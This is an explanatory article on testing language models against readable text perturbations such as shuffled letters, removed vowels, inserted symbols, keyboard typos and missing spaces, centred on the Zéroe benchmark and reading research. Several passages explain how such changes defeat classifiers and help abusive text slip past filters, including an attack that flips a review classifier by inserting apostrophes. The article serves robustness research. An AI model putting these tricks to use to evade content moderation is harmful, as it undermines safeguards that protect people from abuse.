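# Testing language models on text that people can still read: shuffled letters, missing spaces, phonetic respellings and look-alike characters

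## Background: from typo tests to perturbations that people can still read

A perturbation is a change to the spelling, spacing or characters of a text, intended to leave its meaning intact. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) use perturbations to test a model's robustness by scoring it on clean text and again on altered text, then measuring how far the score falls. Most of these tests imitate typing errors. A smaller group includes any alteration that people can supposedly read through, even ones that nobody would make by accident. In *From Hero to Zéroe*, Eger and Benz (2020) introduced Zéroe, a benchmark they called the first large-scale catalogue of such alterations, and illustrated it with ten versions of the sentence "Adversarial attacks are harmless."

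| Perturbation | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inner shuffle | order of the letters between first and last | Aadrreavsil aacttks are hmarsels. |
| Full shuffle | order of all letters | idaAasvrler tstkaac are harmless. |
| Intruders | symbols or spaces inserted | (first word broken up by spaces) at:ta:ck:s are h}ar}m}less. |
| Disemvowelling | vowels removed | dvrsrl ttcks r hrmlss. |
| Truncation | last letter removed | Adversaria attack are harmles. |
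| Segmentation | space between words removed | Adversarial attacksare harmless. |
| Keyboard typos | letters replaced by neighbouring keys | Adverssrial attaxks are harmless. |
| Natural typos | recorded human errors | Adversarial attacs rae harmless. |
| Phonetic | respelling by sound | Advorcariel attaks are harmless. |
| Visual | look-alike characters (approximate rendering) | Ädusrsarīał aṯtacķṣ āre häruplēs. |

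Nine of the rows are easy to read, at least for someone who already knows the sentence, an advantage that a fair test of readers has to remove. The fully shuffled row is readable mainly because two of its words were left unchanged. The disemvowelled row changes "are", although the benchmark's rule is to skip words of three letters or fewer.

### Adversarial examples and blind attacks

The word "attacks" comes from research on adversarial examples. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) define an adversarial attack as a change to a classifier's input that is meant to cause a wrong decision while a human observer still understands the original meaning. The condition about the human observer is important because anyone can make a model fail with gibberish, and the failure is only interesting if a person would have understood the text.

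The condition is fairly easy to meet in computer vision, because small changes to an image's pixels can mislead a classifier without anyone noticing them. Readers can usually see a changed letter, so the condition for text has to be that people can still read it despite noticing the change. How much change people can read through is an empirical question, and a benchmark of this kind depends on a roughly correct answer.

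Eger and Benz divide attacks on text into two levels. High-level attacks replace words with synonyms or paraphrase whole sentences. They normally produce well-formed language, so a failure shows that a system is brittle under ordinary conditions. Low-level attacks change characters or spaces, and often produce corrupt language that people can still understand. A failure on these shows only that the system cannot recover damaged text.

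Attacks also differ in what the attacker has to know about the model. *Learning to Attack* (2020) distinguishes four classes:

- Gradient-based attacks need full knowledge of the model, from which the attacker calculates how each change to the input would move the output.
- Score-based attacks need the model's prediction scores, such as the probability it assigns to each label.
- Decision-based attacks need only its final answer.
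- Blind attacks need nothing at all.

According to the same paper, blind attacks rarely achieve high success rates, as expected of attacks that use no information about the model. They are still practical for a benchmark because the altered text does not depend on the model, so one test set works for every system. However, a blind test estimates typical damage and may greatly underestimate the worst case.

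Zéroe's perturbations are blind in this sense, although its paper uses the broader label "black-box". The perturbations of its forerunner, VIPER, are also blind. Eger and colleagues built VIPER, a "visual perturber" that replaces characters with similar-looking ones, in 2019.

### How one wrong letter breaks a word

Most language models process text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, rather than as individual letters. A subword tokeniser first splits the text into these tokens. A common method, byte-pair encoding, builds the vocabulary from sample text by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols into a new symbol until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Common words tend to end up as single tokens and rare words as several. Each token has a number, which is used to look up a list of values called a vector, and the model computes with these vectors.

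The arrangement saves a lot of computation, but it makes spelling errors disruptive. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) gives the example of "natuee", which is "nature" with one wrong letter. The tokeniser of BERT, a widely used language model of the time, splits it into "nat", "ue" and "e". The model therefore doesn't receive the vector for "nature" and has to infer the meaning from three fragments that have little to do with it.

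Other kinds of typo have the same effect. *From Tokens to Words*, a 2024 study of how models reassemble split words, uses the example of "development", which is a single token in the tokeniser it examines. Swapping two letters ("develpoment") yields "de", "vel", "p" and "oment". Dropping a letter ("develoment") yields "de", "vel" and "oment". Adding one ("develfopment") yields "dev", "elf", "op" and "ment", which is particularly unhelpful because "elf" is itself a word.

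Sometimes a fragment is also a token that the model was rarely trained on. *LiteToken* (2026) gives the example of "assembly", a single token that becomes "ass" plus "sembly" when a third "s" is added. The token "sembly" is left over from the merging process and rarely appears in normal text.

Different tokenisers split the same misspelling in different ways. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) compared fourteen tokenisers and listed what happens when "doctor" becomes "doctro". Llama-3.2's tokeniser produces "do", "ct" and "ro", while GPT-4o's produces "doct" and "ro". ByT5 works on single bytes, so only the order of the last two letters changes. The researchers explain that typos can do more harm to tokenisers that keep whole words together, because one wrong character can turn a familiar unit into an unfamiliar combination.

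Edit distance measures the same damage on the page, as the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. "Harmles" is one edit away from "harmless", "hrmlss" is two, and the shuffled "hmarsels" is four. A small edit distance can still mean a large change for the model: "natuee" is only one edit from "nature", but all of its tokens are different. People may still be able to read text with a large edit distance from the original, as the inner-shuffled sentence suggests.

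### The typo tests that came first

The best-known early demonstration is Belinkov and Bisk's *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017). It starts with a widely shared online text saying, in scrambled spelling, that a Cambridge study found that letter order doesn't matter as long as the first and last letters stay in place. People can read the text without much difficulty, but Google Translate returned nonsense when given a German version in February 2018.

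Belinkov and Bisk then tested the weakness systematically on transcripts of TED talks, translating French, German and Czech into English. They altered the source text in five ways:

- Swap exchanges two adjacent letters once per word, sparing the first and last ("noise" becomes "nosie").
- Middle Random shuffles everything between the first and last letters ("nisoe").
- Fully Random shuffles the whole word ("iones").
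- Keyboard Typo replaces one letter per word with an adjacent key ("noide").
- Natural noise replaces a word with an error that people had actually made, wherever the collected records contained one.

The natural errors came from Wikipedia edit histories and the writing of language learners. Of the three systems, char2char worked on characters throughout, charCNN built a representation of each word from its characters, and Nematus used subword tokens. The scores below are in BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how much a translation's word sequences overlap with those of a human reference.

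| Source language, system | Clean | Swap | Middle Random | Fully Random | Keyboard | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French, charCNN | 42.54 | 10.52 | 9.71 | 1.71 | 8.26 | 17.42 |
| Czech, charCNN | 25.99 | 6.56 | 6.67 | 1.50 | 7.13 | 10.20 |
| Czech, char2char | 25.71 | 3.90 | 4.24 | 0.25 | 2.88 | 11.42 |
| Czech, Nematus | 29.65 | 2.94 | 4.09 | 0.66 | 1.41 | 11.88 |

Access to characters did not protect the character-based systems from the noise. Keyboard typos change only one letter in a word, yet in three of the four rows they did more harm than shuffling all the inner letters. Belinkov and Bisk suggest that a letter foreign to the word breaks the patterns a system has learned to rely on. Natural errors look milder, but the comparison is uneven because the records supplied replacements for only about 40 to 50 per cent of the words in the test texts, whereas the synthetic noise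 changed every word long enough to qualify.

An off-the-shelf spelling corrector recovered only part of the loss on French and German. Natural errors lowered Google Translate's BLEU score on French from 43.3 to 16.7, and replacing each detected mistake with the first suggestion from Google's spell-checker raised it to 21.4. On German, the score fell from 38.7 to 18.6, and correction raised it to 25.0. On Czech, correction lowered the score slightly, from 12.3 to 11.2, probably because the language's many inflected forms gave the corrector too many candidates.

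A system's design can also make it immune to one perturbation without helping it handle others. Belinkov and Bisk built a model that represents each word by the average of its letters, so letter order has no effect. On French, it scored 34.26 on both clean and scrambled text, but only 4.27 on text with keyboard typos.

The other remedy was adversarial training, adding perturbed examples to the training data. It worked well on the kind of noise used in training but poorly on other kinds. A French charCNN trained on fully shuffled words scored 39.73 on fully shuffled text but 3.11 on keyboard typos. Training on a mixture of shuffling, keyboard typos and natural errors gave the best average across clean and noisy texts, 35.70, but somewhat lowered the score on clean text.

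Natural errors were the hardest to prepare for, and no model trained only on synthetic noise did well on them. In a sample of about 40 of the German errors, 34 per cent came from the sounds of the language (such as "Tud" for "Tut") and another 32 per cent were omitted letters. None of the four synthetic types was designed to produce either kind, which may explain the poor results. The sample is tiny, so the percentages are rough, but the synthetic noise clearly differs from the errors people make.

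A follow-up, *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019), reported more encouraging results. Training on a mix of artificial errors recovered between 20 per cent (Czech) and 50 per cent (German) of the BLEU points lost to natural errors, but it had no significant effect on a further test set of noisy text.

Meanwhile, random typos became a standard tool. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) allows four edits: swapping two adjacent letters, dropping a letter, adding one, and hitting a neighbouring key. To keep the sentence readable, it limits these edits to the inside of a word and skips very common words and words under four letters. The attack tries one edit after another until the model's prediction changes. It therefore looks for the most damaging single typo, whereas Belinkov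 and Bisk measured the effect of typos chosen without regard to the model's prediction.

Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, used much the same edits at random, and added repeated letters, changes of case and a list of common misspellings from Wikipedia. Typo tests have changed little since. *CHAOS* (2025), which tests robustness on questions about charts, inserts, deletes, replaces and swaps random characters. The typo baseline in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) either doubles a letter or replaces it with one from a neighbouring key.

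All of these tests imitate accidental typing errors. None of the lists includes words with their vowels removed, underscores in the middle of words or Cyrillic letters in place of Latin ones, although people make these changes deliberately.

### Zéroe's selection rule

Eger and Benz instead wanted as many perturbations as possible, with the single constraint that people are robust to them. A change therefore qualifies even if it is rare in ordinary writing, but not if it leaves readers guessing. Eger and colleagues had already raised this problem of readability against Belinkov and Bisk when they presented VIPER, noting that fully random shuffling was the strongest of the earlier attacks but also much harder for people to undo.

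The catalogue still includes full shuffling. Eger and Benz added it "for completeness" and say they do not expect people to cope well with it. This is evidently why the abstract mentions nine attack modes while the catalogue has ten. For comparing models with people, full shuffling is best treated as a reference point outside the rule.

Four of the ten perturbations have counterparts in Belinkov and Bisk: the two shuffles, keyboard typos and natural errors. Three of the other six partly fill gaps in the earlier synthetic noise. Phonetic respelling covers errors of sound, and disemvowelling and truncation cover some cases of missing letters.

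Eger and Benz also argue that low-level attacks are the more realistic threat. They say a spammer or an abusive commenter looking for a synonym that fools a filter would need to know the filter's training data or inner workings, or have unlimited access to its predictions, and would also need dictionaries or similar resources. They would need none of this to insert a few underscores, write "Hilter" for "Hitler" or respell a word by sound.

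This argument is persuasive about automated synonym search. It is weaker against paraphrase in general, because a person can reword an insult by hand to get it past a filter without knowing anything about the model. It also does not justify every perturbation in the catalogue, since few commenters would disguise four words in five. Eger and Benz concede that their noises are not always natural, in the sense of being frequent in large collections such as Wikipedia, and claim only that ordinary people can decipher them. The readability rule is therefore the firmer basis, but it depends on evidence about readers, which Eger and Benz took from earlier research on reading, language learning and texting.

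### What p and φ control

Two settings determine how much of a text changes. The perturbation level, p, is the share of words that the test sets out to alter. Zéroe uses three values: 0.2 (low), 0.5 (mid) and 0.8 (high). The procedure for each sentence runs as follows:

1. Draw a word at random from those not yet drawn.
2. Flip a weighted coin that says "alter" with probability p.
3. If it does, perturb the word.
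4. Stop once the share of altered words reaches p, or when no words remain.

Because each word gets only one coin flip and the process stops at the target, p is an upper limit on the share of words altered. In a ten-word sentence at p = 0.5, an average of five words would be altered without the stopping rule. The rule caps the number at five, which lowers the average to about 4.4. Words that an attack skips because they are too short can lower the share further.

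The second setting, the character-level probability φ, applies inside an attacked word. For look-alike characters, φ is the chance that a given letter changes. For intruders, it is the chance that a symbol appears between two neighbouring letters. Keyboard typos also become more frequent within the word as φ rises. Eger and Benz set φ equal to p throughout for simplicity.

A letter changes only if its word is selected for attack (probability p) and the letter itself is then chosen (probability φ). Because the simplification sets φ equal to p, the expected share of changed letters is p × φ = p². Raising p fourfold, from 0.2 to 0.8, therefore raises that share sixteenfold, from 4 to 64 per cent.

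Truncation has no second setting. It removes one letter from each attacked word, however high p may be. The difference is easiest to see in an idealised sentence of ten words with five letters each, ignoring the small shortfall from the stopping rule:

| p | Words attacked | Letters replaced by look-alikes | Symbols inserted | Letters removed by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 2 (4%) | 1.6 | 2 (4%) |
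| 0.5 | 5 | 12.5 (25%) | 10 | 5 (10%) |
| 0.8 | 8 | 32 (64%) | 25.6 | 8 (16%) |

Look-alikes and truncation change the same number of letters at the low level, but look-alikes change four times as many at the high level. Eger and Benz state that their attacks are not directly comparable, and a ranking at p = 0.8 partly reflects how much text each perturbation altered.

To compare tasks, Eger and Benz divide a model's score on perturbed text by its score on clean text, which gives the relative score, s*(p) = s(p) / s(0). A model that falls from 90 per cent accuracy to 45 has a relative score of 0.5. (Altıntaş and colleagues report the complement, the share of clean performance lost, which is also 0.5 here.) The relative score adjusts for how well the model did on clean text, but not for how much each perturbation changes the text. To account for that, Eger and Benz also plot performance against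 the edit distance between the clean and perturbed test texts, which puts a truncated sentence and a sentence full of look-alikes on a common scale.

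## Changes to letters: shuffling, missing letters, inserted symbols and typing errors

Seven of Zéroe's ten perturbations alter individual words by reordering letters, removing them, putting symbols between them or replacing them with wrong ones. Eger and Benz define each with a short rule, usually including a minimum word length. The examples below apply these rules to "problem", except the last, which is taken from their paper because natural errors have to come from records of real mistakes.

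| Perturbation | Rule | Eligible words | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner shuffle | Reorder all letters except the first and last at random | 3 letters or more | problem → pbolrem |
| Full shuffle | Reorder all letters at random | 2 letters or more | problem → lmbpero |
| Intruders | Insert a symbol between neighbouring letters with probability φ, using the same symbol throughout the word | 3 letters or more | problem → pr-ob-le-m |
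| Disemvowelling | Remove every a, e, i, o and u | 4 letters or more, not all vowels | problem → prblm |
| Truncation | Remove the last letter | 3 letters or more | problem → proble |
| Keyboard typos | Replace letters with their neighbours on an English keyboard, more of them as φ rises | no minimum stated | problem → ptoblwm |
| Natural errors | Replace the word with a misspelling from Wikipedia's edit history | words with a recorded error | attacks → attacs |

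The length limits have a large effect because short words are common in English. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) reports that words of fewer than four characters make up about 44 per cent of the British National Corpus, a collection of roughly 100 million words of British English. Zéroe allows inner shuffling from three letters, but a three-letter word has only one inner letter, so the real minimum is four. In text with the same mix of word lengths, a test at p = 0.8 would alter at most about 45 per cent of the words on average (0.8 × 56). The actual share would be lower because a random shuffle leaves the two inner letters of a four-letter word in place half the time, and words like "been" and "soon" cannot change at all.

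Disemvowelling has the same upper limit if it follows its stated rule. The printed example breaks that rule by removing the vowels from "are". Following the rule would have given "dvrsrl ttcks are hrmlss", which is easier to read. The difference would be larger in ordinary prose, where removing vowels from short words turns "you", "of" and "it" into "y", "f" and "t".

### Moving letters

Belinkov and Bisk used a scrambled online text that attributes its claim about letter order to a Cambridge study that never existed. Matt Davis, a researcher at the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit in Cambridge, says the claim probably comes from Graham Rawlinson's 1976 doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham. Rawlinson later recalled that randomising the middle letters of words had little or no effect on skilled readers' understanding.

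For inner shuffling, Eger and Benz rely on *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres* (Rayner, White and colleagues, 2006), which measured how much jumbled letters slow people down. Thirty students at the University of Durham read 80 sentences while an eye tracker followed their gaze. In the altered sentences, every content word longer than four letters had two neighbouring letters swapped, which affected about 40 per cent of all words. The swap came at the beginning, inside or at the end of the word.

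| Letters swapped | Example | Words per minute | Change in speed | Fixations per sentence | Average fixation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | could, solve, problem | 255 | – | 10.4 | 236 ms |
| Inner | cuold, slove, probelm | 227 | −11% | 11.4 | 244 ms |
| Final | coudl, sloev, problme | 189 | −26% | 12.6 | 246 ms |
| Initial | oculd, oslve, rpoblem | 163 | −36% | 13.0 | 259 ms |

A fixation is a moment when the eyes rest on one spot, and harder text produces more and longer fixations. Swaps at the start of words also made readers return to earlier text more often, with backward movements making up 21.5 per cent of fixations, compared with 15.0 per cent in normal sentences. The students answered comprehension questions with high accuracy, although half said they had not understood a few words. Rayner and colleagues think the measured slowdowns are underestimates because the short grammatical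 words were all left intact.

The pattern agrees with other research. *Effects of Adult Aging on Letter Position Coding in Reading* reports that earlier studies of young adults found a word's outer letters, especially its first letters, to be particularly important for reading. Keeping the first and last letters in place is therefore a sensible rule.

However, the experiment tested a milder change than the benchmark makes. Rayner and colleagues swapped two neighbouring letters, whereas Zéroe shuffles all the letters between the first and last. The six different inner letters of "harmless" have 720 possible orders, and only five of those differ from the correct one by a single swap of neighbours. A random shuffle will therefore almost never produce the kind of word that the students read.

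Davis uses sentences from BBC News to show how much the choice of shuffle matters. "Big ccunoil tax ineesacrs tihs yaer hvae seezueqd the inmcoes of mnay pneosenirs", about council tax and pensioners' incomes, takes some effort to read, and a sentence containing "magltheuansr" ("manslaughter") is harder still. Both follow the same rule as the online text, which is much easier to read. Davis and his colleagues attribute that ease partly to the online text's short words, which stay intact and preserve the grammar. In one 15-word sentence of that text, eight words are unchanged.

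Zéroe's inner shuffle also leaves short words unchanged, but it lacks several other features that make the online text easy to read. In the online text, letters tend to move only one place, as in "porbelm" rather than "pborlem". The scrambled words also roughly keep their sound ("toatl" rather than "ttaol"), and none of them spells another word. Rayner and colleagues add, from related work, that "susnhine" is harder to identify than "sunhsine" because its swap crosses the boundary between "sun" and "shine". A random shuffle does not control for any of these factors. The evidence that people can read inner-shuffled words is therefore good for words of four or five letters and much weaker for long ones.

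Fully shuffled words are probably hard to read, since reading speed in the experiment fell by more than a third when only the letters at the beginning of long words changed places. The capital A in Zéroe's printed example, "idaAasvrler", helps readers somewhat by showing which letter came first, but a lowercase word would lack this clue.

### Why shuffled words can still be told apart

A reader who ignored the order of inner letters could not tell "form" and "from" apart. Sperduti and Moreo investigated how often this kind of confusion could arise in English. They sorted the inner letters of each word alphabetically, so that every inner shuffle of a word becomes the same string ("ebddeimng" for "embedding"). Two words collide if they produce the same string, as "form" and "from" do.

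The researchers' copy of the British National Corpus contained 1,094,782 different word forms. When they sorted the inner letters of each form, only 1,372, about 0.12 per cent, became identical to another form. Sorting all the letters, which corresponds to a full shuffle, raised the number to 13,904, or about 1.27 per cent, because pairs such as "listen" and "silent" also become identical.

These percentages understate how often collisions occur in running text, because they count common and rare words equally. The 1,372 colliding forms occurred an average of 1,828 times each, or about 2.5 million times in total, which is one word in forty. With all letters sorted, the average was 2,567 and the total about 36 million, more than a third of the corpus. Many of these collisions are harmless. "With" collides with "whit", for instance, but few sentences leave doubt about which is meant. Still,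 full shuffling makes far more words depend on context to be identified.

To test how well context identifies the original word, Sperduti and Moreo replaced each colliding word in the corpus sentences with a blank, had BERT score the candidates, and counted how often the original word ranked first. It ranked first in 96.58 per cent of about 2.6 million cases for inner shuffling and in 97.01 per cent of about 36 million for full shuffling. Results varied widely between words. BERT was right in 99.7 per cent of the cases listed for "form" against "from", but in only 39.1 per cent of those for "spectre" against "sceptre".

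The high averages are less impressive than they look, partly because BERT nearly always had just two words to choose between for inner shuffling. The rest of the sentence was also spelled correctly, whereas in a shuffled text the neighbouring words are damaged too. Always choosing the more common word would also work well for pairs like "with" and "whit", where one word is far more common than the other, but the study gives no score for that strategy. It found almost no correlation between a word's frequency and BERT's accuracy (0.099 for inner shuffling), which suggests that frequency is not the whole explanation.

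The results support only the claim that English text usually contains enough information to identify a word without the order of its inner letters. Exceptions are possible but take some effort to construct. Davis quotes "The sprehas had ponits and patles", which could describe sherpas with pitons and plates, or shapers with points and pleats. Readers may also fail to find the right word even when only one fits, as with "magltheuansr" (manslaughter).

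Sperduti and Moreo also tested whether a model could learn from scrambled text. They trained small BERT models from scratch on three versions of English Wikipedia: one clean, one with each word's inner letters sorted, and one with all of each word's letters sorted. Both sorted versions left words of fewer than four letters intact. The scores below are averages on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, after increasing amounts of training.

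| Training text | 0.5M steps | 1M steps | 1.5M steps | 2M steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.712 | – | – | – |
| Inner letters sorted | 0.675 | 0.685 | 0.705 | 0.709 |
| All letters sorted | 0.694 | 0.694 | 0.692 | 0.694 |

With equal training, sorting the inner letters lowered the score by 0.037 points. Longer training nearly closed the gap, but the inner-sorted model then had four times as many steps as the clean model, which might also have improved with more. The model trained on fully sorted words did not benefit from extra training. Sperduti and Moreo take this as a sign that full sorting destroys information, whereas inner sorting mostly disguises it. Oddly, the fully sorted model scored higher than the inner-sorted one at 0.5 million steps, even though its text contained less information. All three models scored lowest on judging whether a sentence is grammatical, with 0.195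 for clean text, 0.106 for inner sorting and 0.072 for full sorting.

None of this shows that the models could read shuffled words as people do. Alphabetical sorting always turns "people" into "pelope", and the tokeniser built for the inner-sorted text has a token for it. The model can learn what "pelope" means like any other word, without using its resemblance to "people". Zéroe's shuffles are random, so the same word may look different each time, and a model trained on normal spelling has had no chance to memorise the shuffled forms.

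### Removing letters

Eger and Benz say that disemvowelling is common in text messages and on social media and that people presumably need little effort to read it. They cite a 2010 paper by danah boyd and colleagues about retweeting on Twitter, which is an unusual source for a claim about reading effort. Research on word recognition offers better, though indirect, support.

*Tracking the Emergence of the Consonant Bias in Visual-Word Recognition* reports that many experiments in different languages have found that skilled adult readers rely more on consonants than on vowels. In one of these, New and colleagues showed French readers a made-up word before a real one and timed how quickly they recognised the real word. They recognised "DIVA" faster after "duvo", which shares its consonants, than after "rifa", which shares its vowels. The made-up word appeared for only 50 milliseconds, so the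 advantage arises early in reading.

Hebrew and Arabic writing usually omits vowels, apart from some long ones. According to *The differential time course for consonant and vowel processing in Arabic*, readers can use partial information about a word's consonants, but not its vowels, to narrow down the possible words. But readers of Arabic have two advantages over readers of English. Arabic consonants form roots that carry much of a word's meaning, and readers of Arabic have practised with this kind of spelling all their lives.

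The same English consonants can also fit several words. *Spanish word generation dataset from structured consonant prompts* gives the example of "STR", which an English speaker could complete as "stair", "stare", "store" or "steer". Disemvowelling often creates this ambiguity, so readers depend on context far more than they do with shuffled letters. Inner shuffling can confuse "form" with "from", but removing the vowels turns "form", "from", "farm", "firm", "frame" and "forum" all into "frm".

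The research therefore supports removing vowels rather than consonants, if letters must be removed. It does not show that people can easily read sentences in which most of the longer words are missing their vowels. In the French experiment, the vowels were wrong rather than missing, and the word to be recognised was always spelled in full.

Truncation is much gentler because it removes only one letter. Eger and Benz justify it by saying that people can easily predict a word's ending from its beginning, citing a 1995 chapter by Jeffrey Elman. The eye-tracking results partly fit this. Beginnings mattered most, but disturbing the end of a word slowed readers more than twice as much as disturbing the inside. The last letter is therefore not an especially safe one to remove, although removing it leaves the others in order.

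A single missing letter can also produce a different word. Truncation turns "they" into "the", "your" into "you" and "and" into "an". In the benchmark's example, it turns "attacks" into "attack", removing the plural. Most such changes are easy to repair from the surrounding words, but a spell-checker that looks at one word at a time would miss them.

### Inserting symbols

Eger and Benz point out that people insert symbols into words on social media to get past censorship. Their list of symbols to insert contains the space and most common punctuation marks, but the printed version omits the underscore, which they mention elsewhere as a typical choice. They say the effect on readers may be small, depending on the symbols. Each word receives only one kind of symbol, which presumably helps because readers can learn to ignore a repeated mark.

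In *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems*, Formento, Foo and colleagues (2023) tested this by adapting a standard reading-aloud test. Two readers pronounced lists of words altered at Zéroe's high level, with insertions in most of the gaps between letters.

| Insertion | Example | Words per minute | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | financially | 86.6 | 0% |
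| Apostrophes only | f'i'na'n'c'i'al'l'y | 63.4 | 1.4% |
| Mixed symbols | f)i^n>a]n{c-i{a}l∗l{y' | 32.5 | 6.2% |
| Letters | fdiunlavnyckiwaulvlwyv | 7.0 | 71.4% |

Two readers are too few for precise estimates, but the differences are very large. Apostrophes reduced reading speed by about 27 per cent and rarely caused mistakes, whereas inserted letters made the words almost unreadable. The likely reason is that a misplaced apostrophe is obviously not part of the word's spelling, while nothing distinguishes an inserted letter from the letters that belong there.

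Formento and colleagues label the mixed symbols as Zéroe's method, but mixing symbols within a word breaks Zéroe's stated rule. Zéroe's actual intruders use one symbol per word and change it from word to word, so their readability is probably between that of the mixed symbols and that of the apostrophes. It will also depend on the symbol. A space is likely to be harder to ignore than an apostrophe because it normally marks the end of a word.

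The same study shows how little an attacker has to insert when the model's scores are available. The researchers attacked a version of BERT that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 83.8 per cent accuracy. Unlike Zéroe, which inserts symbols without using the model's scores, their attack first found the words that most affected the prediction, then tried an apostrophe or a hyphen at different places inside them. Accuracy fell to 17.4 per cent, with only 18 per cent of the words altered. In one example, changing "without" to "withou't" in the sentence "the movie is without intent" changed the prediction from negative to positive.

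Deleting the symbols before the text reaches the model can block the attack, but it can also lower accuracy on clean text because punctuation has legitimate uses. Removing all punctuation stopped the attack but reduced accuracy on clean reviews by 2.6 percentage points, or by 0.6 when the researchers also retrained the model on text without punctuation. Removing only the marks inside words reduced accuracy by 1.2 points, and an attacker could get around this defence by adding a space next to the mark. Leaving apostrophes and hyphens in place, since they belong in words such as "don't" and "well-known", avoided the loss on clean text, but attackers could still insert those two symbols.

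Adversarial training helped less. With hyphens as the inserted symbol, it raised accuracy under attack from 29.4 to 36.8 per cent, far below the trained model's 84.4 per cent on clean reviews.

### Wrong letters

Reading research gives keyboard typos the least support of any perturbation in the catalogue, although they look the most ordinary. Rayner and colleagues compare their 2006 results with a 1975 experiment by Rayner and Kaiser, which replaced letters instead of swapping them. The table gives reading time as a multiple of the time for normal text. The figures for swaps are calculated from the 2006 reading speeds.

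| Position in the word | Neighbours swapped | Replaced with similar-looking letters | Replaced with dissimilar letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner | probelm: 1.1 | pncblem: 2 | prkylem: 3 |
| Final | problme: 1.3 | problnc: 2 | problky: 3 |
| Initial | rpoblem: 1.6 | qroblem: 2.5 | fyoblem: 4 |

The two experiments are three decades apart, so the comparison is rough, but replacing letters slowed readers far more than moving them, wherever in the word the change occurred. Replacement also reduced comprehension, except when inner letters were replaced with similar-looking ones. Rayner and colleagues conclude that people need a word's specific letters to identify it and cannot make up for missing ones from context alone. Replacement removes some of those letters and adds misleading ones, while a swap keeps them all.

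Keyboard typos replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key, which usually looks nothing like the original, so most of them count as substitutions by dissimilar letters. The number of typos in a word rises with φ, but Eger and Benz do not give an exact formula. If φ is the chance that each letter changes, as it is for look-alikes, "problem" would have five or six of its seven letters replaced at the high level. It could become "otivken", which nobody could be expected to read. The printed example has one wrong letter in "Adverssrial" and one in "attaxks", which corresponds to a much lower setting.

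A steep fall in a model's performance on heavy keyboard typos is weak evidence that it reads differently from people, since people would struggle with the same text. Human readers find replaced letters harder than moved ones, and Belinkov and Bisk's translation systems mostly lost more quality from one keyboard typo per word than from shuffling all the inner letters. The low level, at which most altered words have only one or two wrong letters, allows a fairer comparison.

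Natural errors avoid excessive damage because they don't depend on φ. The perturbation level determines only how many words to replace. Eger and Benz list several sources of error in the records: spelling by sound, omitted letters, wrong grammatical forms, swapped keys and combinations of these.

Eger and Benz cite no reading research for natural errors, and a real mistake can change the letters that matter most for reading. In their example, "are" becomes "rae", which moves the first letter. However, a misspelling normally shows up in an edit history when an editor corrects it, so at least one reader worked out what the writer meant, with the rest of the article to help.

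## Missing spaces between words

Segmentation perturbations delete spaces between words without changing any letters. *BERT-Defense* (Keller, Mackensen and Eger, 2021), a study of how to repair Zéroe's perturbations, gives the example "Aman isdriving a car."

### Which spaces disappear

For most of Zéroe's perturbations, p is the share of words to alter. For segmentation, it is the probability of joining the first two words of a sentence. Eger and Benz lower the probability for each later word, to p², p³ and so on, to prevent "giant" words. The sentence "A man is driving a car" has five spaces that could disappear:

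| Space between | Probability of deletion | p = 0.2 | p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, man | p | 20% | 80% |
| man, is | p² | 4% | 64% |
| is, driving | p³ | 0.8% | 51% |
| driving, a | p⁴ | 0.16% | 41% |
| a, car | p⁵ | 0.03% | 33% |

At the low level, the sentence loses an average of 0.25 spaces and stays intact about three times in four. At the high level, it loses an average of 2.7 and stays intact 1.4 per cent of the time. A longer sentence would not lose many more, because under this rule the average cannot exceed p / (1 − p), which is 0.25 spaces at the low level, 1 at the middle level and 4 at the high level. The losses are concentrated at the start of the sentence.

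That is the literal reading of the rule, but Eger and Benz do not specify whether the probability returns to p after a space survives. Published examples suggest that it does. One of Keller and colleagues' sentences, altered at p = 0.3, reads "Two large dogs runningin some grass." The missing space is the fourth, which would disappear less than 1 per cent of the time if the probability kept falling, but 30 per cent of the time if it returned to p after each surviving space. An example picked for illustration is weak evidence, but the difference matters. If the probability does return to p, "A man is driving a car" would lose an average of 0.9 spaces at the low level, more than three times as many as under the literal reading, and 3.4 at the high level.

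Segmentation changes little text on either reading. Each join is a single edit, so the sentence is about three edits from the original at p = 0.8, whereas look-alike characters would replace about 11 of its 17 letters.

Eger and Benz don't apply segmentation to one of their three tasks, part-of-speech tagging, in which a model labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. The answer key has separate labels for "is" (auxiliary) and "driving" (verb). The model can give the single string "isdriving" only one label, and neither would be right for the whole string.

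### How people read text without spaces

Eger and Benz justify segmentation by pointing out that people learn to divide unsegmented input into words in infancy. They cite *A Bayesian Framework for Word Segmentation* by Goldwater, Griffiths and Johnson (2009), which models how a learner could find words in speech. Infants have to do this because speakers rarely pause between words, but they do it by ear, before they can spell. An adult reading "isdriving" relies on knowledge of written words, gained from years of reading text with spaces. Reading experiments test directly whether people can read joined words, but their results conflict on how hard it is.

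Epelboim, Booth and Steinman (1994), in *Reading unspaced text*, recorded people's eye movements as they read passages with and without spaces, silently and aloud. Removing the spaces lengthened fixations and slowed reading, but only modestly. Comprehension and the percentage of backward eye movements stayed the same. The only large change was that the eyes moved forward in shorter jumps. This may be because each line held the same number of words in both versions, so the unspaced lines were narrower, and readers made roughly the same number of jumps per line. The researchers concluded that words, rather than the spaces between them, may guide the eyes through a text.

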